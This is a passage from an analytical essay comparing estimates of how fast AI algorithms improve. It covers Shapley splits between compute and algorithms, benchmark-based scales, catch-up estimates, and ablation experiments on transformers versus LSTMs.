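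Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the shares still depend on the two models compared and on the fitted coefficients. If $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ were at the lower or upper end of its published interval (0.028 or 0.212) and nothing else changed, the share attributed to algorithms in this example would be 19% or 64%. Neither study gives intervals for its Shapley shares.

### Image classifiers

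Erdil and Besiroglu compared 11 pairs of well-known classifiers, including these five:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms' share of progress ranges from about 25% to about 70%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute have been roughly equally important, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more later.

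Algorithms' share of the gain declines partly because later models also benefited from more training data. ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 had no more training data than AlexNet, so algorithms and compute account for their whole gain over it. When the contribution of data is excluded, algorithms account for 49% of the remaining gain between AlexNet and ViT-e but only 33% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, so their share also fell relative to that of compute.

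A point of accuracy is harder to gain at 85% than at 60%, which might also distort the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore repeated the calculation with log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 100%, and every algorithmic share changed by less than two points. The error reductions listed beside the shares don't add up. They are 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet50 and 10.4 from ResNet50 to BiT-L, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The other rows suggest that the 23.7 should be about 13.8. This mistake needn't affect the shares, because they come from the equation's predictions.

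### Language models

Ho and colleagues divided the fall in perplexity among four causes: more parameters, more training data, better use of parameters and better use of data. In the table, "scale" is the sum of the first two and "algorithms" is the sum of the last two. The table's last column comes from the revised paper of December 2024.

| From | To | Scale | Algorithms | Algorithms, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
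| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% | 13% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% | 5% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information over longer sequences, and Gopher is a 2021 model from DeepMind. The LSTM and the 2018 transformer were trained on the same amount of text, so nearly all the increase in scale in that row comes from more parameters.

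Ho and colleagues' headline estimate is that algorithms contributed 5% to 40% of the gains and scale 60% to 95%. These limits are the lowest and highest shares among 12 pairs of models, not a confidence interval. The true uncertainty is larger, and in the revision they describe the shares as point estimates for illustration only.

The estimated pace of algorithmic progress is almost the same for language models as for image classifiers, but algorithms account for a much smaller share of the overall progress in language models. The most likely reason is that language models grew more, in both parameters and training data, while most of the image classifiers used the same million or so photographs.

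### Shares of effective compute

Ho and colleagues also divide progress without using perplexity. They start in 2014, the year of the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute. From then to 2023, the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months gives the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. According to the paper, the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold in total.

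Factors multiply, so the natural way to split them is by their logarithms, which add:

$$\frac{\ln 22{,}000}{\ln 22{,}000 + \ln 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{10.0}{10.0 + 13.8} \approx 42\%$$

If compute grew a million-fold, algorithms account for 42% of progress and compute for 58%, whichever is counted first. Ho and colleagues put compute's share higher, at slightly under two-thirds. A chart in the revised paper shows compute growing 17 million-fold, which gives shares of 37.5% for algorithms and 62.5% for compute. The growth rate they cite, a doubling every six months, yields only a 260,000-fold increase in nine years, and shares of 44% and 56%. Uncertainty about algorithms affects the split more, since with million-fold growth in compute, their share is 28% if their doubling time is 14 months and 52% if it is 5 months.

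The researchers call the 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, and they never observed it directly. They say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. They trace much of the rest to innovations that help only at larger scale, which makes it harder to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute.

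Averaging over orders does not explain why 42% is higher than nearly every share in the Shapley table. In the ImageNet example, six years of better algorithms are worth a 490-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew 100-fold. Dividing progress in proportion to the logarithms of those factors, without averaging, gives algorithms 57%, the same as the Shapley value.

One reason for the gap is the choice of models. The 42% uses the average growth of compute budgets, while the table pairs famous models that were often far bigger than their predecessors. This probably explains only part of the gap, because nine years of progress at the preferred equation's rate would have a logarithmic share of about a third even if compute had grown 100-million-fold, the full range of the dataset. The Shapley share between the 2012 recurrent network and Gopher, also nine years apart, is 22%.

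The rest may arise because the fitted equation attributes almost all algorithmic progress to better use of data. A tenfold gain in effective data shrinks the data penalty by about 9%, while ten times the parameters shrink the parameter penalty by about 14%. Both count as a tenfold gain in effective compute, but the gain in data lowers the loss less. Only the Shapley shares reflect this difference. The regression can't reliably separate parameter efficiency from data efficiency, so the difference is not a good reason to prefer them. The logarithmic share depends only on the overall rate of algorithmic progress, which the evidence supports better.

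### Why the share of algorithms fell

In both studies, algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in later comparisons. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of both, thinks algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate, but compute grew so much that algorithms came to seem less important. He gives this explanation in *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

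If algorithms always double effective compute every eight months, their share of its logarithmic growth falls as compute budgets grow faster. The share is 60% if budgets double every year, 43% if they double every six months, and 27% if they double every three months. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in compute to around 2018, shortly before GPT-2.

As further support, Ho and colleagues say that compute grew by an average of 2% a year between the 2012 network and GPT-2, and by 9% a year between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3. These can't be ordinary growth rates, because compute budgets were doubling every six months. They may be growth rates for the logarithm of compute, which would still mean faster growth in the later period.

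Ho and colleagues consider two other explanations. The transformer may have been an exceptional invention that later ones didn't match, or innovation may have been slowing generally. They find both less convincing because their test for a change of pace, though weak, showed no slowdown after the transformer arrived. The Shapley shares can't be used to distinguish between the explanations, since the equation behind them assumes a constant pace. Besiroglu's explanation fits the data and seems the most likely.

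If he is right, algorithms' share of progress depends on how much companies spend as well as on what researchers discover. In the same article, Lukas Finnveden of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy says compute should remain the larger contributor as long as budgets grow at least fourfold a year, but that algorithms could overtake it if investment slows. On the logarithmic measure, the two contribute equally when compute grows only as fast as algorithmic efficiency, which at these estimates is a little under threefold a year.

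### No fixed share for the field

In the two studies, the share of progress due to algorithms varies almost threefold for images and eightfold for language, even within one benchmark and one fitted equation. This is a reason to stop treating the share as a constant, perhaps half, as the older comparisons encouraged people to do. A statement such as "algorithms account for a third of progress" therefore means little unless the models and the period are specified.

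Newer data have the same pattern. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. This let them separate progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies, which isn't possible with Epoch's equations.

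Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide up the differences in scores across models, rather than the improvement from one model to another. Compute explains 32% of the differences across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. Shared algorithmic progress explains only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample. This low share is expected because the models differ in age by at most two and a half years, while the 95th-percentile model used over 1,300 times as much compute as the 5th-percentile one.

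Scale accounts for most of the progress at the frontier. The compute behind the best model rose almost 5,000-fold during the period, while shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5. If those were the only two causes, shared progress would account for 19% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute to scale 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. In the same dataset, the contribution of scale fell for the smallest models that could reach a fixed, low score.

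The frontier trend may also have changed direction since then. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho writes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. In such a year, software would account for most of the progress even if it improved no faster than before.

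## Comparing released models of equal capability

Both regressions need an equation that links compute and date to performance. A more direct method needs only released models and estimates of their training compute. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a level of performance.
2. Find the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute.
3. See which of them used the least compute for their date.
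4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that compute over time. The slope is the rate of progress.

Hernandez and Brown also held performance fixed, but they trained every network themselves on the same photographs. Released models differ in their training data and purpose as well as in their algorithms.

Ho and colleagues tried a simple version of this comparison in an appendix to their language-model study. They took three well-known models and looked for later ones with a similar loss.

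| Reference model | Range of losses | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

The first two ranges overlap, but their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. The Gopher range is also so wide that models at its two ends are far from equal in capability. Under OpenAI's older scaling law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048, going from a loss of 2.32 to 1.87 takes about 90 times the compute. Ho and colleagues also describe the savings as between 5-fold and 100-fold a year, which doesn't fit their halving times. Those figures make more sense as totals over about three years.

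Epoch AI didn't rely on comparing released models of equal capability, because the result depends so much on the reference model and few later models have both a matching loss and a known amount of compute. Still, the rates from these comparisons fall on both sides of the threefold yearly gain from the regression.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is rarely useful for long. Early models fail nearly every question, and within a year or two the best ones answer nearly all of them. In 2025 Ho and four co-authors at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to get around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $D_j$, and that the score depends on the difference:

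$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_j (C_m - D_j)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the ImageNet regression, and $\alpha_j$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an $\alpha$ of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

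To get from capability to efficiency, they related it to training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$, a developer can reach the same capability with $\ln F_m$ lower by $\Delta b/k$. The researchers estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the four models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was

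$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This design avoids one weakness of the earlier regressions. Within a Llama generation, compute varies while the algorithms stay the same, so the effect of better algorithms can't be mistaken for the effect of compute. But the results depend entirely on 12 models from one company, and the three generations give different values of $k$. The table also includes two other ways of estimating $k$.

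| Models used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |
| All models, in a regression with dates | about 0.12 | 20 | 7–40 |

The estimated rate rises from under 3 to 20 as $k$ falls by about half, so it is as sensitive to the effect of compute as the perplexity regression was. The estimate in the first row is probably too low. Later models had both more compute and better algorithms, so a slope estimated without dates includes some of the gains from algorithms in the effect of compute. The last row corrects for dates but reintroduces collinearity. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

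Their central estimate across the Llama generations is a factor of 6, with a range of 1 to 50. Ho's later table for Epoch AI lists the lower end as 2. The difference matters because a factor of 1 means no progress.

### The direct method on the new scale

The researchers then used the direct method to check the result. They sorted models into bands of capability 0.3 units wide and, in each band, tracked the first model and each later one that used less compute than any before it. Ten bands had enough of these models to fit a trend line. From the least to the most capable band, the compute needed fell each year by factors of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2, with a median of 10.

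The bands overlap, so the ten measurements are not independent. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10. With $k$ at 0.168, a band of 0.3 units spans a sixfold difference in compute, so an ordinary small model at the bottom of a band can look like a big advance on one at the top. The researchers call the method quite unreliable and put more trust in their main estimate.

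Their best illustration of the danger is a pair of models from the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 had used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a month of progress and compounding it over a year gives

$$5^{12} \approx 244 \text{ million}$$

The fivefold difference arose because two companies had worked in parallel and one had used far more compute than the other, not because anyone found a fivefold saving in that month. Over two years, the same difference would imply a plausible 2.2-fold gain a year. When two models are released only a few weeks apart, the calculation turns differences between companies into a very high annual rate.

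### Catch-up progress since 2023

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, considers the direct method the most intuitive and made it his main analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models dating from March 2023 to September 2025. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The table shows six of his 12 lines.

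| Minimum score | Period | Record-setting models | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023–July 2025 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 25 | July 2024–July 2025 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | December 2024–September 2025 | 5 | 17 |
| 40 | January–September 2025 | 6 | 16 |
| 45 | February–September 2025 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | August–September 2025 | 2 | 2.1 |

The median of all the lines is a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of their logarithms, with no weight on scores of 50 and above, gives 57, which Scher rounds to 60. The median looks like the better summary, because removing the line for a score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but barely changes the median.

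That line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. GPT-5 and Grok 4 illustrate the same problem, but it isn't the whole explanation. Even without Grok 3, the line implies a gain of more than 3,000-fold a year. In the comments, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results, since their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought the wide spread of results showed that the method was unreliable.

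Some weaknesses push the estimated rate up. The line for each level uses only the models with the lowest compute, so a model whose compute is badly underestimated can set the line, while an overestimate usually has no effect. A few such underestimates led an early version of the analysis to give a factor of 200. The lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points start with GPT-4, the first model in the data to pass those scores. Weaker models had probably passed some of them with less compute, so starting with GPT-4 makes the later savings look larger than they were.

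Scher also compared two models from one developer, Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or 46-fold a year. This is more convincing than a comparison between companies, but the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that it cost around ten times as much to run.

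Scher's overall estimate is a 20-fold reduction in compute a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. To make it testable, he predicted the compute needed to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026. The most efficient model a year earlier had used $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and he expected this to fall to about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$. Shah, working from the same data, expected about $3 \times 10^{23}$, a 13-fold reduction. Their forecasts are fairly close even though they disagree about the method. Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change, so a fair test must use the 2025 version.

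### Lower estimates

Two other studies from 2025 found slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, used a statistical model instead of separate lines. Ho's table for Epoch AI lists its result as a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. Because the interval extends so far above the estimate, the result is also consistent with much faster progress.

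Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score, rather than training compute. They found that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can download and host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year for better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the hardware factor at about 1.3 and the algorithmic factor at 3.22 (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

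Prices are public, whereas training compute often has to be guessed. But a lower price doesn't always mean that training took less compute. A developer who trains a small model on an unusually large amount of text spends more on training and less on each answer, so the price falls without any saving in training compute.

The measured fall in price also depends on whether it accounts for the number of tokens in an answer. Scher found that the price per million tokens at a fixed score fell by a factor of 37 or 82 a year, depending on how he averaged the levels, but those figures leave out the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. The full cost fell more slowly, which he regards as a small reason to lower his estimate for training.

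### Why the answers differ

The table lists the main estimates. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others only show the slowest and fastest results.

| Study | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Direct, similar loss | 1.7–4.1 | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slope from Llama models | 6 | 1–50 across generations |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression with dates | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
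| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct, similar capability | 10 | 2–400 across bands |
| Scher | Direct, minimum score | 16 or 57 | 2–30,000 across levels |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |

The studies partly measure different things. Scher estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a result that a model has already achieved. This affects how soon a smaller company or a hostile group could build an equivalent model. Forecasting the most capable future models instead requires knowing how much algorithmic progress improves the models a developer can build with a given budget. Nobody can observe that directly, but the main Rosetta Stone estimate is an attempt to infer it from the Llama models.

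Catch-up progress is probably faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and often know roughly how the leader reached it. The leader may also have spent more than necessary to get there first, and if a later company avoids that excess, the saving counts as progress.

Distillation widens the gap. Ho's post for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction if only DistilBERT's training is counted, but there is no reduction once BERT's is included, because BERT had to be trained first. Scher includes distilled models, which is right for measuring catch-up progress, since followers can learn from existing models, but a measure of frontier progress has to include the teacher's compute.

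The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models from its main estimate. Including them changes the factor from 6 to 5, so distillation doesn't seem to explain much of the spread. This is weak evidence, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so some models in the main estimate may be distilled too.

The newer studies also count some gains from post-training, which the perplexity regression excluded. The largest recent gain of this kind came from teaching models to reason step by step before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) used lines through released models to estimate the gain from early reasoning models. According to Ho's table for Epoch AI, it was roughly tenfold on tests such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems. This one-time gain equals about two years of progress at threefold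 a year, so a study that covers 2024 and 2025 should find faster progress than one that ends in 2023. The gain is probably smaller on tasks that need little reasoning, and each answer takes extra compute.

Developers may also train their models to do well on the benchmarks that people watch. The Rosetta Stone paper tests for this by comparing models' capability on benchmarks that large developers report with their capability on benchmarks that none of them report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. If real, it would be equivalent to a factor of 2 in compute, with $k$ at 0.168. Spread over two or three years of progress, that explains little of the gap between 3 and 16. However, the test can't detect training that raises scores on both kinds of benchmark without making a model more useful.

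### Did progress speed up?

The older and newer figures would also be consistent if progress had really sped up. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for a change in how fast the capability of leading models was growing and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the compute behind the leading models grew fourfold a year throughout, it added $0.168 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.23$ units a year. The rest, 0.12 units before the break and 0.46 after it, would be due to better algorithms and data:

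$$e^{0.12/0.168} \approx 2 \qquad\qquad e^{0.46/0.168} \approx 15$$

Efficiency would have gone from doubling every year to growing 15-fold a year. The older estimates of about 3-fold a year and the newer ones of 10- to 20-fold could then both be roughly right for the periods they cover.

The evidence for the break is suggestive at best. The researchers had decided beforehand to count only a doubling of the pace as an acceleration, and the measured ratio of 1.95 falls just short. In simulations with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time. The timing does fit the arrival of reasoning models later that year, and the length of software tasks that models can complete also began to grow faster in 2024. But if reasoning models caused the break, some of the apparent reduction in training compute came from using more compute to generate each answer.

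### Ho's estimate of tenfold a year

In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is a factor of 10 a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, or from a doubling every year to one every two months. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho based it on his judgement of the literature rather than a calculation, and he admits that it might change from one day to the next.

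Ho cites the rough agreement between studies as support for rapid progress, though selection bias makes that agreement less reassuring. Ho also cites public statements by AI companies and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. We can estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score from how MMLU scores rose with compute across OpenAI's earlier models. The estimate implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

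That case supports "several times a year" better than ten. But because it spans five years, it would understate the current rate if progress sped up near the end. The evidence for ten times a year comes mostly from the Rosetta Stone and Scher results and from the gains from post-training, which Ho thinks existing estimates don't fully capture. His interval includes every central estimate in the table except Scher's 57 and the slowest of the three older comparisons.

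Ho himself finds the implications hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use its training compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

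## Training experiments on architecture, scale and data

Ho sees two likely reasons why measured progress has been faster than the visible changes in design would suggest. Some innovations may save more compute in larger training runs, so the growth in training compute can look like better algorithms. Much of the gain may also come from better training data. Comparisons of released models can't separate these causes well, so several researchers have trained small models and changed one thing at a time.

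### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues published the most detailed experiments on network design in November 2025 and have since revised them. This account uses their latest version. The older figures still appear in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML and in Ho's post for Epoch AI.

| | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
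| Transformer's gain over an LSTM at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 | 29 |
| Total gain from 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Yearly factor | 2.23 | 2.1 |

An ablation experiment removes one part of a working system, or swaps it for an older one, to measure how much the part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and trained variants of it on C4, a large collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate for each variant and recorded the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a perplexity of 200, so the models predicted text very badly.

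The components swapped in the experiments are standard. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting parameters, normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, position encoding marks the order of the tokens, and the activation function is the nonlinear step in each layer.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
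| AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler kind of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Older parts may work better together than in a modern network, in which case single ablations overstate each gain. The size of the overlap is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted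 3.55.

Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three things that are hard to test at this size: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The combined gain is about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated.

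### Two curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor at larger scale. They trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs of many widths, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each design they took the lowest loss at every compute budget, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest. With $R$ for the reducible loss, the results were

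$$R_{\text{transformer}} = \frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}, \qquad R_{\text{LSTM}} = \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}$$

Cutting the reducible loss by a tenth takes 3.1 times the compute with a transformer and 4.8 times with an LSTM. Each further cut of a tenth therefore widens the gap between them by about half. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's gain as a function of its compute:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

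Ten times the compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. A 30-fold increase, from $10^{15}$ to $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, multiplies it by 3.7, from 7.9 to 29.

The retro transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes since 2017 help about equally at every scale, and they found the same for the choice of optimiser. This is an approximation, because the small difference in exponents, if real, would roughly double the modern design's advantage between $10^{15}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP.

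Their second scale-dependent improvement is Chinchilla scaling. Much as Ho and colleagues had done, they calculated how much compute the older scaling law's split between model size and data wastes, rather than training models to measure it. The waste is almost zero around $10^{20}$ FLOP but reaches a factor of 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

The calculation assumes that developers followed the older law exactly. For a training run with GPT-3's compute, the formula implies that doing so would use about 11 times as much compute as necessary. The split OpenAI chose used only about three times as much as necessary, because GPT-3 was much smaller than the older law implied. The figure of 3.7 could therefore be too high as well.

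### How far the extrapolation reaches

Gundlach and colleagues take $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. Extending the curves to that point gives the following estimates for the years since 2012.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older split | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
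| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

This works out to a factor of 2.1 a year over 11 years, or a doubling about every 11 months. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, a long tail of small innovations or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

The 352 figure depends heavily on extrapolation. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest transformer in the experiment took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train, so its curve has to stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve has to stay straight for about eight. The first two rows of the table multiply to about 1,300, so an LSTM would need $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match an early-style transformer trained on $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, and the largest LSTM in the experiment used about eight orders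 of magnitude less than that.

To test how much the slopes matter, they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from a factor of 485 to a factor of 35,860, equivalent to yearly factors of 1.8 and 2.6, so the extrapolated yearly rate varies much less than the extrapolated total. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain throughout this range.

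The statistical errors on the exponents are tiny, but they don't account for larger risks, such as the small size of the models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the vocabulary table takes up over 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than a million for processing sequences. This could distort the exponents, since later researchers traced the older scaling law's wrong exponents partly to small models and to the treatment of vocabulary parameters.

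The LSTM might also scale better if it had received as much work as transformers. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They did search for good learning rates at 11 widths, remove a form of regularisation that was hurting the LSTM, and check that a second layer didn't help. Ho adds in his post for Epoch AI that the pattern of scale-dependence could change with scale, and he would like to see the experiment repeated with larger budgets.

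Gundlach and colleagues cite some outside support for the direction of the result. In Droppo and Elibol's work on speech models, transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, though other studies found that architecture hardly affects the slope. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their estimate of the transformer's gain at 2017 budgets, a factor of 77, with a factor of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But the regression gave 7.2 and later 9.6, so the comparison doesn't support their estimate. The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, at least over the range they tested, but its size at the frontier is much less certain.

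If the advantage does grow, progress has been very uneven. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain since 2012 at perhaps 20-fold, or a factor of 1.3 a year, which is slower than Moore's law. That is the relevant rate for a student with one graphics card, while a company with many of them gained a factor of 2.1 a year.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar comparison using the paper's earlier figures. With budgets growing as they did historically, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. These doubling times are measured from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. Spread over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the same 155-fold gain is a doubling every 18 months.

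Forethought also suspects that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale-dependence. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but two other studies found that it keeps growing with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP. These estimates disagree, but either would increase both the total and the part of it that depends on scale.

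### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho thinks better data may account for most of the gain. Developers have moved from barely filtered web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments for their models.

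The main example in an August 2025 version of this argument is Alibaba's Qwen3. Its design and training setup are nearly the same as Llama 2's, but it performs far better, and the obvious difference is the training data. Llama 2 may well be better at answering questions about obscure material such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test this.

This explains rapid progress on benchmarks better than it explains the perplexity regression. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that better training data helps only slightly when the test is to predict a fixed set of old texts. Ho isn't sure the effect is large enough to explain even the benchmark progress, because some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues note that a tenfold efficiency gain has been claimed for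 one newer dataset, DCLM, but that most older web datasets in the same comparison are within a factor of 3 of one another.

### Training every recipe on every corpus

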